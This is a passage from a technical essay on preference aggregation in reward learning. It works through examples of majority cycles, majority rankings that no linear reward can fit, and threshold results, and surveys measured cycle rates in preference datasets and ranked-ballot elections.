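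Their example has only two features, and linear evaluators can produce it. The first evaluator's weights of (−1, −2) give the three responses rewards of −1, −2 and −3. The second's weights of (−1, 2) give −1, 2 and 1, and the third's weights of (2, 1) give 2, 1 and 3. Two of the three evaluators prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) note in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that if three options in a plane don't lie on a line, a linear reward can produce any differences between them, so all three rankings in a cycle are feasible.

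### Majority rankings that are not feasible

In the next example, the majority preferences form a complete ranking with no cycle, but no linear reward can reproduce it. There are two features and four options: p₁ = (1, 0), p₂ = (0, 1), p₃ = (−1, −1) and a = (0, 0). Negative values can mean below average.

| Weights | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | a | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 3 | −1 | −2 | 0 | p₁, a, p₂, p₃ |
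| (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | −2 | 0 | p₂, a, p₁, p₃ |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 | 3 | 0 | p₃, a, p₁, p₂ |

The six pairs come out as follows, with each column showing the option that the evaluator prefers:

| Pair | (3, −1) | (−1, 3) | (−1, −2) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and p₁ | p₁ | a | a | a |
| a and p₂ | a | p₂ | a | a |
| a and p₃ | a | a | p₃ | a |
| p₁ and p₂ | p₁ | p₂ | p₁ | p₁ |
| p₁ and p₃ | p₁ | p₁ | p₃ | p₁ |
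| p₂ and p₃ | p₂ | p₂ | p₃ | p₂ |

The majority ranking is a, p₁, p₂, p₃. A scalar reward fits it with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The difference vectors of a's three wins are (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1). With a weight of 1 on each, they sum to zero, so no linear reward can rank a above all three. There is no cycle, and the net flow is 3 at a and −1 at each of the others, but the features still cancel.

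No linear reward can score a higher than all three of p₁, p₂ and p₃, because a is their average. More generally, a linear reward over a finite set of options reaches its highest value at an extreme point, which is an option that is not a weighted average of the others. Every extreme point can come first under some θ, while any other option can at best tie for first.

Majority voting has no such bias towards extremes. Here, each of the three evaluators has a different favourite and ranks option a second. When a is compared with any of the favourites, only that favourite's supporter votes against a, so a wins every contest by two to one. An answer that balances three partisan answers can easily be in this position, and a linear reward on features that place it between them will never rank it first.

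Averaging the evaluators' weights still gives a linear compromise. The average here is (1/3, 0), which puts p₁ first even though two evaluators prefer a. The average also depends on the lengths of the weight vectors, which rankings do not determine. If the second evaluator's weights were (−10, 30), their ranking would be unchanged, but the average would put p₂ first.

Ge and colleagues published an example with seven options and three features. One option, a, is at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). The other six are the unit vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃ and their negatives. The evaluators' weights are (1, 2ε, ε), (2ε, 1, ε) and (2ε, ε, 1), where ε is a positive number below 1/5. With ε = 0.1, each evaluator gives a reward of 1 to a favourite unit vector, 0.325 to a, and at most 0.2 to everything else. So a is again everyone's second choice, and it beats each favourite by two to one. The full majority ranking is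 a, e₁, e₂, e₃, −e₃, −e₂, −e₁.

Ge and colleagues show that option a cannot come first. Its reward is a quarter of the sum of the three weights, which is less than the largest of the weights' absolute values, and one of the other six options always has a reward equal to that absolute value.

Here the feature differences sum to zero when a over e₁ is counted three times, a over e₂ twice, a over e₃ twice and a over −e₁ once. The eight copies of a add up to (2, 2, 2), and so do the features of the options it beat. This conflict includes a unanimous comparison, since all three evaluators prefer a to −e₁. The other three comparisons are compatible without it. Under θ = (−1, −1, −1), a has a reward of −0.75 and beats e₁, e₂ and e₃, which each have a reward of −1, but −e₁ has a reward of 1 and beats a.

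A majority ranking can also be infeasible when every option is able to come first. Place four options at points of the compass: north at (0, 3), south at (0, −1), west at (−2, 0) and east at (2, 0). None is an average of the others. Evaluators with weights (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −3) rank them

- north, east, south, west;
- north, west, south, east; and
- south, east, west, north.

Two of the three evaluators prefer north to each other option, two prefer south to east, two prefer south to west, and two prefer east to west, so the majority ranking is north, south, east, west. No linear reward can produce this ranking. The line from north to south crosses the line from east to west at the origin, so if north and south both scored higher than east and west, the origin would have to score higher than itself. The difference vectors show the same contradiction. They are (2, 3) for north over west,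 (2, −1) for south over west and (−2, −1) for south over east. A linear reward would have to give each of them a positive score, but they sum to zero when the last one is counted twice.

The smallest example of this kind of conflict has four options. With three, every ranking is feasible unless the options lie on a line. In that case, each evaluator ranks them in one direction or the other, and the majority ranking is the direction with more support, which is also feasible.

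One standard requirement for methods of learning rewards, pairwise majority consistency, is that a method return the majority ranking when one exists. Ge and colleagues add the condition that the ranking be feasible, and they use the seven-option example to show why. Hollender and Kraiczy define the requirement without that condition, as do Nasipuri and colleagues. Under their definitions, the four-option example proves that no method restricted to linear rewards always satisfies the requirement. Under Ge and colleagues' definition, the example does not count against a method, because its majority ranking is infeasible.

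### Conflicts spread over several prompts

In both examples so far, the options compete with one another. Evaluators usually compare responses to the same prompt, and most prompts have only a few responses, so a linear reward with many features can often order the responses to any single prompt as required. Doing this for every prompt is harder because the reward must use the same weights throughout.

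Suppose the three evaluators from the majority cycle each label one prompt. The features are accuracy, warmth and brevity, as in the medical example.

| Prompt | Evaluator's weights | Preferred response | Rejected response | Difference vector | Evaluator's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 1) | (8, 5, 6) | (7, 6, 6) | (1, −1, 0) | 40 and 39 |
| 2 | (1, 3, 2) | (5, 7, 4) | (5, 6, 5) | (0, 1, −1) | 34 and 33 |
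| 3 | (2, 1, 3) | (6, 4, 9) | (7, 4, 8) | (−1, 0, 1) | 43 and 42 |

These are the difference vectors of the majority cycle, and they again sum to zero with a weight of 1 on each. A linear reward would have to weight accuracy above warmth, warmth above brevity, and brevity above accuracy.

The responses do not form a cycle, however, because all six are different and each appears in only one comparison. A nonlinear scalar reward can give 1 to the three preferred responses and 0 to the three rejected ones. This works even if the reward depends only on the features, because no two responses have the same features.

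The labels in this example represent the group well. If all three evaluators had labelled all three prompts, the same responses would have won by two to one, because the difference vectors are the same as before. Collecting more labels from these evaluators would therefore not remove the conflict.

When each prompt has only one label, though, much less disagreement is enough to rule out every linear reward. Suppose one evaluator likes long answers, another likes short ones, and each labels a different prompt. On both prompts, the longer answer has 50 more words. With length as the only feature, the difference vectors are 50 and −50, and no weight fits both labels. If both people had judged both pairs, each vote would have been tied, so the conflict depends entirely on who labelled which prompt.

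Such sparse data is common. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) say that developers typically don't keep annotators' identities when they collect preference data, so a dataset may effectively contain a single choice per person. They also assume that for any direction in feature space, one can find a prompt and two responses whose difference vector points that way. If that is even roughly true, prompts like the three above are not hard to find.

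#### Features that combine the prompt with the response

Adding features that describe only the prompt does not help. Both responses to a prompt have the same values on those features, so the values cancel in the difference vector. The developer needs features that combine the prompt with an attribute of the response, such as "accuracy, if this is prompt 1" and "accuracy, if this is prompt 2". Three prompts and three attributes make nine such features, and the difference vectors become

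- (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) for prompt 1,
- (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0) for prompt 2, and
- (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0, 1) for prompt 3.

No two of them have a non-zero entry in the same place, so they can no longer cancel. Joining the three evaluators' weight vectors end to end gives (3, 2, 1, 1, 3, 2, 2, 1, 3), which fits all three comparisons with a gap of 1.

With this solution, a label on prompt 1 no longer affects any score on prompt 2, which removes part of what makes a linear reward useful. A developer with thousands of prompts would have to sort them into types and learn separate weights for each type.

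Whether that is sensible depends on why the labels differed. Perhaps most people would want accuracy on prompt 1 because it was a medical question, warmth on prompt 2 because it came from someone in mourning, and brevity on prompt 3 because it asked for a quick fact. Separate weights would then reflect real differences between the prompts. But the prompts may instead have gone to three people with fixed and different tastes, in which case the new weights for prompt 1 only reflect the taste of the person who labelled it. The three labels are the same under both explanations. To tell which explanation is right, the developer would need to know who gave each label and to have several labels from each person on different kinds of prompt.

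Combining features in this way does not resolve the majority cycle or the infeasible majority ranking, because all the options in those examples can be answers to one prompt. For a single prompt, the combined features are just copies of the old ones.

#### Evidence from real preference data

An experiment by Nasipuri and colleagues suggests that conflicts between prompts occur in practice. They used the Habermas Machine dataset, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model on a topic under debate. In each trial, they combined the majority comparisons from 500 groups, leaving out enough comparisons to break every cycle. They then looked for a single set of weights, each between −1 and 1, that fit all the remaining comparisons with a reward gap of at least 0.00001. Where no such weights existed, their method could adjust the scores of individual statements,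 and on average it had to make small adjustments.

If the 768-dimensional embeddings are in general position, a linear reward can put four statements in any order, so the obstacle must come from combining topics, not from any single topic. This evidence is indirect. There may be weights that fit every comparison by a smaller gap, and the participants' own preferences may not have been linear.

### How many types of evaluator and features a conflict needs

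When everyone judges every pair, two types of evaluator cannot produce a majority cycle or a majority ranking that no linear reward can satisfy. Suppose 60% of evaluators have one weight vector and 40% have another. The majority vote matches the 60% on every pair, so the majority ranking is the larger type's ranking, and that type's weights reproduce it.

The argument still works if the remaining 40% hold many different views. It also works when one type makes up exactly half the evaluators, because no majority can form without some of its members. A conflict therefore requires at least three types, each with less than half the evaluators.

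This guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Ge and colleagues, and later Hollender and Kraiczy, construct cases with two types of unequal size in which training returns a reward that reverses a unanimous preference.

With one feature, only two rankings are feasible, each the reverse of the other, so there are at most two types. The majority therefore cannot form a cycle or produce an infeasible ranking, however many people vote.

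The examples above show that two features are enough to produce an ordering that no linear reward can satisfy, but some of the evaluators in them have negative weights. If everyone agrees that more of each feature is better, two features are not enough. We can line up the evaluators by how much they care about the first feature relative to the second. For any two options, preferences then switch at most once along the line. Every majority therefore includes the middle evaluator, or both middle ones if the number of evaluators is even, so a middle evaluator's weights fit every majority comparison.

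With three features, conflicts are possible again even when all weights are positive. The evaluators in the first majority cycle and in Ge and colleagues' seven-option example all have positive weights. The table gives the smallest numbers that can produce each conflict.

| Conflict | Types of evaluator | Features | Features if all weights are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority cycle | 3 | 2 | 3 |
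| Infeasible majority ranking | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Across prompts, everyone judges every pair | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Across prompts, one label per prompt | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, two evaluators with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) are enough to produce orderings that no linear reward can satisfy. The first evaluator prefers a response that gains a point on the first feature and loses one on the second. On another prompt, the second evaluator prefers a response that loses a point on the first feature and gains one on the second.

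Some larger patterns of disagreement need more features. For example, k evaluators might rank k options arranged in a circle, each starting at a different option and going clockwise. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) reports a result by Bogomolnaia and Laslier about evaluators who prefer options closer to an ideal point. They cannot have these k rankings if the options and ideal points lie in a space of only k − 2 dimensions. A linear evaluator behaves like one whose ideal point is extremely far away, so the result also applies to linear rewards. These rankings therefore need at least k − 1 features. That number is enough because k options in general position can then be ranked in any order. With three options, these rankings again need two features.

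### Whether the evaluators must be irrational

Two of the three conflicts arise because the reward must be linear, not because the evaluators are confused. In the four-option example, the group's ranking of a, p₁, p₂, p₃ is as consistent as any individual's. In the example with three prompts, a nonlinear scalar reward satisfies everyone.

Voters with consistent rankings can produce cyclic majorities, an observation Elkind and colleagues trace to Condorcet in 1785. Here, majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. A person who held all three preferences would seem confused and be hard to satisfy, but none of the three evaluators does. Each agrees with two of the majorities and dissents from the third, so a different pair makes up each majority. No individual's ranking can contain a cycle, because every evaluator assigns each option a number.

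*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contains a similar example in which three people score every response on an absolute scale. The first response gets scores of 2, 4 and 9. Each person has a full ranking of the responses, yet a randomly chosen person prefers the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each with probability two thirds.

The evaluators can also be written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Hollender and Kraiczy treat these principles as voters and model each one as a direction in the embedding, so that a response further along the helpfulness direction counts as more helpful. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent some high-level concepts approximately as directions. If it holds for three principles, their rankings of three responses can form the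 same cyclic pattern without any annotator error.

Real people do sometimes have cyclic preferences of their own. *REBEL* (2024), citing psychological and economic work from as early as 1954, gives two sources of cycles in preference data: pooling different groups, and people who judge different pairs on different features. Suppose someone picks the more accurate of two answers if their accuracy scores differ by at least 2, and otherwise picks the briefer one. Consider three answers:

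| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| g | 9 | 3 |
| h | 8 | 5 |
| i | 7 | 7 |

This person prefers h to g and i to h, because in each case the preferred answer is briefer and almost as accurate. But g is 2 points more accurate than i, so the person prefers g to i, which completes a cycle. No evaluator who gives each answer a fixed score, linear or not, could have these preferences.

A developer therefore cannot determine the cause of a cycle from pooled data alone, but can investigate by asking the same people about all three pairs. If each person gives a consistent ranking and the majorities still cycle, the cause is disagreement between people.

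Careless mistakes can also produce a cycle, but independent errors average out in a larger sample. If the population consists of the three types in the first example, and each type makes up less than half of it, a larger sample makes the cycle more certain.

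## When majority judgments stay consistent, and how often they do not

The last section's examples used evaluators whose weights were chosen to produce a conflict. In an ordinary population, majority judgments may be consistent. Four conditions each guarantee that one linear reward fits a set of comparisons. All four assume that every evaluator has their own weight vector and judges every pair. They differ in how much agreement they require and what they assume about the spread of the evaluators' weights.

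### Unanimous comparisons

If every evaluator agrees with every comparison on a list, any one evaluator's weights fit the whole list. The evaluators' weight vectors can also be multiplied by any nonnegative numbers, not all zero, and added together, and the result still fits because a sum of positive reward gaps is positive.

A developer may want more than this, namely a reward that will never reverse a unanimous preference, even between responses that nobody has written yet. Only the nonnegative combinations of the evaluators' vectors θ₁, …, θₙ can promise that. Call a difference vector v unopposed if ⟨θᵢ, v⟩ ≥ 0 for every evaluator i. By Farkas's lemma, a close relative of Gordan's theorem, a weight vector θ satisfies ⟨θ, v⟩ ≥ 0 for every unopposed v exactly when

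θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ, with no λᵢ negative.

To see why no other θ works, take a θ outside the cone of such combinations. Let p be the point of the cone nearest to θ, and let v = p − θ. A small step from p in the direction of any θᵢ stays inside the cone and cannot come closer to θ, so ⟨θᵢ, v⟩ ≥ 0. Small steps along p in either direction also stay inside the cone, so ⟨p, v⟩ = 0. Therefore ⟨θ, v⟩ = ⟨p, v⟩ − ⟨v, v⟩ < 0, and θ reverses a comparison that no evaluator opposes. If all the evaluators strictly favour some difference vector, adding a small multiple of it to v makes the reversed comparison strictly unanimous.

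The weights (9/11, 0, 5/11), which ranked the medical answers a, c, b, are not a nonnegative combination of the three evaluators' weights, because each evaluator gives warmth some weight and these give it none. The evaluators don't agree unanimously on any pair among a, b and c, so that ranking reverses no unanimous preference. But all three prefer a warm answer with features (5, 10, 5), which they score 6.0, 8.5 and 5.5, to a cold one with features (6, 0, 6), which they score 4.8, 1.8 and 5.4. The weights (9/11, 0, 5/11) reverse this preference, giving the warm answer about 6.4 and the cold one about 7.6.

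The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about social welfare in 1955, with lotteries as the options. Someone who maximises expected utility values a lottery by a weighted sum of its probabilities, and so is a linear evaluator whose features are probabilities. If society also maximises expected utility and never opposes a preference that everyone shares, its utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with no negative weights. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify the population's average utility as the target of reward learning. The theorem only partly supports this target, because it does not require equal weights. Equal weights are also hard to define when people's rankings reveal the directions of their vectors but not the lengths.

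Unanimity is a strong assumption, and Halpern and colleagues do not expect it to be common in practice. It is also hard to verify from small panels. If 10% of a population disagrees with the majority on a comparison, four randomly chosen annotators will still all side with the majority about 66% of the time. Unanimous labels from different panels can therefore conflict, because there may be no one who agrees with all of them.

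### Weights spread symmetrically around a centre

If the evaluators' weight vectors are spread symmetrically around a centre c, so that each evaluator at θ has a counterpart at 2c − θ, then c ranks any two options the same way as the majority whenever a majority prefers one of them.

The proof pairs each evaluator with their counterpart. For a comparison with difference vector v, the two people's reward gaps add up to 2⟨c, v⟩. If ⟨c, v⟩ is negative, at least one person in each pair opposes the comparison, so it cannot have a majority. If ⟨c, v⟩ is zero, the two people cancel out or are both indifferent, and the vote is tied. A majority is therefore possible only when ⟨c, v⟩ is positive, so c fits every comparison that has a majority.

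Otto Davis, Morris DeGroot and Melvin Hinich proved a result of this kind in 1972 for voters who prefer options close to an ideal point, and Jean-Michel Grandmont proved a more general one in 1978. Aouad and colleagues extend it to people who choose inconsistently. They assume each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own reward. Let t be the average reward of the first option minus that of the second. If t rises while everyone's deviation from the average stays fixed, the first option gets a larger share of choices. By symmetry, that share is half when t is zero, so most choices go to the option with the higher average reward. A normal distribution of weights satisfies the condition, and economists routinely assume one when they model differences in taste. Aouad and colleagues' training method, the sign estimator, relies on this result.

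They also give an example in which, without symmetry, most choices go to the option with the lower average reward. In it, 70% of people prefer the first of two options by 1 unit of reward, while 30% prefer the second by a larger amount, M. If M is 10, the second option's average reward is 2.3 units higher, yet about 51% of choices go to the first.

Three separate groups of evaluators can produce a majority cycle. In the last section's example, the weights were (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3), with a centre at (2, 2, 2). The mirror image of (3, 2, 1) through this centre is (1, 2, 3), which nobody held. If three more evaluators held the missing mirror images, all three majorities would become ties and the cycle would disappear.

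To check for symmetry directly, a developer needs enough comparisons from each person to estimate individual weight vectors. A simpler check can only rule symmetry out. If the population is symmetric, one θ fits every majority comparison, so the linear program for feasible rankings should succeed on those comparisons. If the program fails, and each comparison had enough evaluators to make the majority reliable, the population is not symmetric.

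### Comparisons with very large majorities

With d features, one linear reward fits all the comparisons that more than d/(d + 1) of the evaluators support, no matter how the weights are spread.

Suppose no θ fits all the majority judgments. Gordan's theorem then gives a feature-balanced conflict, and by Carathéodory's theorem some conflict has at most d + 1 comparisons. Fewer than 1/(d + 1) of the evaluators oppose each comparison, so the opponents together make up less than the whole population, even if no one opposes more than one comparison. At least one evaluator therefore agrees with every comparison in the conflict. That evaluator's weights would fit the conflict, which is impossible.

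*Sorting from Counterexamples* (Alon, Moran and Moran, 2026) uses this argument for an algorithm that learns a ranking from corrections. Each time the algorithm proposes a complete ranking, someone names a pair that they say is in the wrong order, and some of these corrections are false. A simple majority vote among the rankings still under consideration could produce a cycle, so the algorithm keeps only comparisons whose support exceeds the d/(d + 1) threshold. The proof rules out cycles using only the fact that the difference vectors sum to zero, so it also rules out every other feature-balanced conflict.

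They also describe a way to find a single suitable weight vector. By the centerpoint theorem from geometry, there is a point c such that every closed half-space containing c also contains at least 1/(d + 1) of the evaluators. If c failed to fit a comparison, at least 1/(d + 1) of the evaluators would also fail to support it. So c fits every comparison above the threshold, including comparisons between responses that do not yet exist. Joseph Greenberg derived the same threshold in 1979 for the related question of whether there is always an option that no sufficiently large majority would vote to replace.

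The threshold cannot be lower in general. With two features it is two thirds, and in the four-option example from the last section, option a beat each of the other three with exactly two thirds of the vote. A similar example exists for any number of features d. It has d + 1 difference vectors that sum to zero, any d of which are linearly independent, and d + 1 evaluators who each oppose a different one. Every comparison then has the support of exactly d/(d + 1) of the evaluators, but no θ fits all the comparisons.

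For an embedding of 768 numbers, the threshold is 768/769, or about 99.87%. With 769 evaluators or fewer, a single dissent puts agreement on a comparison at or below the threshold, so the condition requires unanimity.

The threshold can be lower in two cases. First, d can be replaced by the number of independent directions that the evaluators' weight vectors span. If people judge responses only by accuracy, warmth and brevity, and each of these is a direction in the embedding, then d is effectively 3 and the threshold is 75%, however long the embedding is. Second, if there is a difference vector that everyone favours, the threshold falls to (d − 1)/d. This is because each evaluator's vector can be rescaled, without changing their ranking, so that all the vectors lie in a flat space with one dimension fewer, where the centerpoint theorem applies. With positive weights on two features, the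 threshold is one half, which agrees with the earlier finding that simple majorities cannot conflict in that case. With positive weights on three features, it is two thirds, which equals the support for each comparison in the majority cycle.

### Populations with a single peak

Even with many features, the threshold need not approach unanimity if the evaluators' weights form one cluster. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function. Such a distribution has a single peak, and its density falls at least exponentially fast away from that peak. Normal distributions and uniform distributions over any convex region are log-concave.

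Every half-space that contains the mean of a log-concave distribution holds at least 1/e of the distribution, or about 36.8%, in any number of dimensions. This is Grünbaum's inequality, which Alon and colleagues use in another part of their paper. So if the mean weight vector does not fit a comparison, at least 36.8% of the evaluators do not support that comparison. The mean therefore fits every comparison that more than 1 − 1/e of the evaluators (about 63.2%) support. Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff published a voting theorem of this kind in 1991.

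For a population spread evenly over a convex region of d dimensions, the threshold is slightly lower, at 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d.

| Dimensions | Any population | Even spread over a convex region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% |
| 768 | 99.87% | 63.2% |

Smaller majorities can still conflict, even in a smoothly spread population. Suppose that each evaluator divides 100% of their concern among accuracy, warmth and brevity, and that all divisions are equally common. The weights then fill a triangle, which has two dimensions, so the threshold is 5/9, or 55.6%. Now consider three answers:

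| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| j | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| k | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| l | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The difference vector for j over k is (−2, 1, 1), so an evaluator prefers j when their weight on accuracy is below one third, which is true of exactly 5/9 of the population. By the same calculation, 5/9 prefer k to l (those with a weight on warmth below one third), and 5/9 prefer l to j (those with a weight on brevity below one third), so the majority preferences form a cycle. Equal weights on the three features fit every comparison in which the majority is larger than 5/9.

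Both this guarantee and the one from symmetry can fail when the population is clustered. Three equal groups with the weights in the majority cycle produce majorities of 66.7%, above the 63.2% threshold, but no reward fits them. With ten equal groups and at least nine features, ten options can form a cycle in which each comparison has 90% support. Two groups do not cause this problem, for the reason given in the previous section.

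A developer relying on the 63.2% threshold would need more evaluators per comparison than most datasets have. If a population is evenly split, five evaluators will divide at least four to one 37.5% of the time. With 100 evaluators, the standard error on a share near 63% is about 5 percentage points.

### How likely cycles are under random rankings

The four conditions concern whether a linear reward fits. Most research on how often majority judgments are inconsistent counts majority cycles, which bear on whether any scalar reward fits. A linear reward can fail to fit even when there are no cycles. Majorities cannot form a cycle if the options lie on a line and each voter prefers those closer to a personal favourite, a condition that Duncan Black identified in 1948 and that Elkind and colleagues describe. For example, if an odd number of evaluators each have a favourite length of answer, the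 middle evaluator's favourite beats every other length, but a reward that is linear in length cannot rank an answer of intermediate length first.

In the classical model of cycles, every ranking is equally likely and evaluators choose independently. With three evaluators and three options, there are 6³ = 216 possible profiles. A cycle occurs only if each evaluator disagrees with the majority on exactly one of the three comparisons, and on a different one from the other evaluators. Six profiles meet this condition for each of the cycle's two possible directions, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or about 5.6%.

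As the number of evaluators grows, the probability rises to about 8.8%. To derive this figure, consider the margins of a over b, b over c, and c over a. In a large population they are approximately normal, and each pair of margins has a correlation of −1/3, because someone who prefers a to b and b to c cannot prefer c to a. A cycle occurs when all three margins are positive or all three are negative. The standard formula for three normal variables gives

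2 × (1/8 − (3/4π) · arcsin(1/3)) ≈ 0.088.

Liu and colleagues generated populations differently, drawing the shares of the six possible rankings at random, with all combinations of shares equally likely. They found a cycle in about 6% of cases, a somewhat lower figure.

More options make cycles much more likely. Liu and colleagues prove that with n responses and at least three evaluators, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

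1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The quantity that grows is the number of responses, while the number of evaluators can stay at three. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, describe the approach to certainty as polynomial, but the theorem that Liu and colleagues now give is exponential.

Suppose an odd number of evaluators each rank the responses uniformly at random, and the responses are divided into separate groups of three. Each group has at least a 1/18 chance of containing a majority cycle. Because the order within one group is independent of the order within another, the chance that no group contains a cycle is at most 17/18 raised to the number of groups. With 300 responses, that upper bound is about 0.3%.

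Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive strength and stronger responses tend to rank higher. An evaluator builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its strength. The result requires all strengths to lie between two fixed positive limits, and the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of evaluators. The number of evaluators matters because, if the responses stay the same and their strengths differ, adding evaluators eventually makes every majority favour the stronger response, and cycles disappear.

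The theorem is therefore weaker evidence against reward models than it may seem. A language model can generate any number of responses to a prompt, but the theorem assumes that even the worst response keeps a fixed chance of beating the best. It also assumes that evaluators are drawn independently from a distribution in which every ranking is possible. Linear evaluators with few features cannot produce most rankings of a long list, and with a single feature their majorities never cycle, however many responses there are.

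A cycle also need not involve the best response. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle while a fourth beats all of them. As the number of responses n grows, the chance that one response beats every other falls much more slowly than the chance of avoiding all cycles. With three evaluators, the chance of such a winner shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

### One label per comparison

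Many datasets have only one label for each pair of responses. Xiao and colleagues prove that if every pair has exactly one label and the labels contain no cycle, fitting the Bradley–Terry model returns the ranking that the labels imply. This is because the model ranks responses by how many comparisons they win, and in a consistent ranking the first response wins all of its comparisons, the second all but one, and so on. For the same reason, a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest reward even when the others form a cycle. The proof assumes that each response has its own score, so these results do not carry over to linear rewards.

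Xiao and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice despite its theoretical failures, but the explanation is only partial because a single label may not match the majority view. Take the responses p₁, p₂ and p₃ from the four-option example, which the majority ranks in that order, with two-thirds support on each pair. Suppose a different, randomly chosen person labels each pair. All three labels match the majority with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%. They form a cycle with probability 6/27, or about 22%, even though the majority preferences contain no cycle. In the remaining 48% of cases, the labels imply a consistent ranking that differs from the majority's, and the Bradley–Terry model returns that ranking.

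If one person instead ranks all the responses to a prompt, the labels for that prompt cannot cycle. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI describing a procedure that gave each labeler between four and nine responses to rank. The reward model then learns from one person's ranking for each prompt, so conflicts between people can appear only across prompts.

### Measured cycle rates

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) measured cycles in professional designers' judgments of AI-generated graphic designs. Two panels of five designers compared the outputs of four text-to-image models on nine criteria in all, such as typography and color harmony, with 80 prompts per criterion. For comparison, the researchers drew samples of the same size, four options and five people, from three older datasets.

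| Data | Samples with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Graphic designs, by criterion | 6.2% to 15.0% |
| Kinds of sushi | 10.7% |
| Films (MovieLens) | 14.6% |
| AI-generated images (HPSv2) | 6.0% |
| Uniformly random rankings | 21.1% |

Across all nine criteria, 84 of the 720 prompts (11.7%) had a cycle. The researchers found no cycles within any designer's own choices, so all of these came from combining different people's choices. The rates for single criteria are imprecise. The highest count, 12 cycles in 80 prompts, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 24%. The MovieLens figure may be somewhat high. Viewers rate films from 1 to 5 and often give two films the same rating, so turning the ratings into strict rankings may add random disagreement.

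Zhu and colleagues conclude from the low cycle rates that the designers share a weak common ranking, and that their disagreement does not come from factions with opposing tastes. They are right that the judgments are not random, since every criterion showed more agreement than chance would produce. But low cycle rates cannot rule out factions. If three designers had one consistent taste and two had the opposite one, the three would win every vote and there would be no cycles. The data are evidence against three or more equally strong factions, the kind that produce cycles.

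These rates are also weak evidence about whole populations, because with five evaluators, chance alone can reverse a narrow majority and create a cycle. Larger panels would produce fewer cycles if the designers share a weak common ranking, but not if three factions cause the cycles. Panels of one size cannot distinguish these cases.

Elections have far more voters, so chance matters less. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) tested a new voting method on four collections of ranked-ballot elections and counted how often one candidate beat every other head to head.

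| Elections | Number | Average candidates | Average voters | No candidate beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0% |
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 0.4% |
| Scotland | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 1.3% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9* | 33* | 26.4% |

*Averages for the polls that had a winner.

This agrees with several older studies, cited by Elkind and colleagues, that found cycles to be rare in real elections. However, the measure only approximates a cycle rate, because it misses cycles among losing candidates and includes ties, which are common in small polls.

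Both American exceptions were true cycles, and both depended on a narrow margin. In a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis with roughly 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, the three margins were 557, 299 and 46 votes. A small number of voters could have removed either cycle by changing their rankings. A scalar reward that reversed only the narrowest majority preference would have misordered that pair for barely more than half the voters.

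Preference datasets resemble the online polls more than the public elections because they have few evaluators and sometimes many options. They also lack parties and campaigns, which may help voters in public elections rank candidates similarly.

Results also vary widely across other kinds of ranking. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports that some option beats all others in 86% of the rankings it collects, but in only 37% of those that rank cities. In another 28% of the city rankings, some option is unbeaten but ties with at least one other, and the remaining 35% have no unbeaten option. The collection also includes sporting contests such as Formula 1 seasons, so its "voters" are not always people.

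Cycles appear most often when the evaluators are criteria and there are many options. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures of language model performance, such as accuracy, running time and output length, as voters that rank the models. In 51 of the 57 subjects of a standard knowledge test, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle among three models. The search covered every set of three measures drawn from six and counted a subject if it found a single cycle, so the figure reflects the number of chances to find a cycle more than how often three given models form one. The result is still relevant to developers who use written principles as evaluators, since accuracy and speed can conflict as much as helpfulness and harmlessness.

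Such conflicts are known to occur among responses from language models, but there is no comparable rate. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds four test sets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples each, from a dataset that rates responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. In these examples, one response beats a second on one criterion, the second beats a third on another, and the third beats the first. The researchers deliberately searched for these cases, so the counts do not show how common cycles are in ordinary preference data.

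None of these studies tests whether a linear reward can reproduce the majority rankings without cycles, so the cycle rates are a lower limit on how often a linear reward must contradict some majority. The closest evidence on whether it can is still the experiment by Nasipuri and colleagues, in which some conflict seemed to remain after they had removed every cycle.

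## What training does with conflicting comparisons

Training may produce weights that don't reproduce the majority's ranking, even when other weights would. This can happen even if every evaluator has a linear reward, everyone judges every pair, and training reaches the exact minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss.

### Free scores and the Borda count

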